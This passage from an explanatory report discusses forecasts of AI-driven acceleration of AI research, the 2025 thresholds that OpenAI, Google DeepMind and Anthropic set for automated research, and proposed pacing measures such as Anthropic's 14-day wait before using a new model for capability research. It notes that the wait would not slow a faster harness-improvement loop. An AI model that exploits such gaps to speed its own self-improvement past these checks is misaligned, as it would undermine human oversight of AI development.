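Another reason for doubt is that in August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Either the model was wrong or the new estimate is too high, and Lifland and colleagues could not establish why the model would have been so far off. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had also reported only slightly shorter timelines than before, so most of the change came within three months.

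The group's earlier scenario also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. The forecast was closer than many critics would have expected, but it doesn't suggest that the group tends to be too cautious.

Many economists expect bottlenecks other than mental work, such as limited computing power and slow experiments, to hold back progress even with millions of AI researchers. Trammell's doubts about parallel research also suggest this, as do the tests in which models tuned and combined known methods without inventing new ones. But a superhuman researcher by this definition may not need to be especially inventive if it is fast, cheap and available in huge numbers.

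METR's estimate has one advantage over older evidence, which is that METR tried to measure the acceleration itself. Forecasters used to extrapolate from the length of coding tasks that models can complete, and Lifland and colleagues admit that nobody knows what length would amount to full automation. Repeating METR's estimate, or making one for a second company, would be more informative than finding another way to extrapolate from the first estimate.

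### Thresholds and waiting periods

The leading companies have tried to define in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous. They revise these frameworks often, but the versions from 2025 show how they approach the problem:

- **OpenAI.** A model counts as "High" if its effect is like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This triggers stronger security. It counts as "Critical" if it can fully automate the research, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.
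- **Google DeepMind.** The lower level applies when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The higher level applies when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. These levels call for tighter security against theft and a review of whether the risks are acceptable, which also covers large-scale use inside the company.
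- **Anthropic.** The lower level is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It requires strong security and a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. The higher level is a dramatic acceleration of progress, which requires stronger security still.

The same acceleration could therefore count as dangerous at one company and acceptable at another. A doubling of the pace, as in METR's estimate for Anthropic, seems to fit Google DeepMind's lower level but is far below OpenAI's fivefold level. A threshold based on the pace of past progress also involves a delay, because a company can confirm that it has crossed it only after the faster research has taken place.

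In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law to limit the loop directly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI. Amodei considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states could get ahead. Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

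Anthropic has also adopted an experimental rule, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay.

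The wait could become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the law, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), which cites Reuters.

A 14-day wait has little effect on a slow loop. If a company trains a new frontier model every four months, the wait adds at most 12% to each cycle, and probably less, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If a cycle took only two weeks, the same wait could double its length. Evaluators can also use the time to look for problems before the model starts to influence its successor.

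As described, though, the rule applies only when Anthropic has trained a new model. It would not slow down a much faster loop such as Meta-Harness, which keeps the same model and improves its harness.
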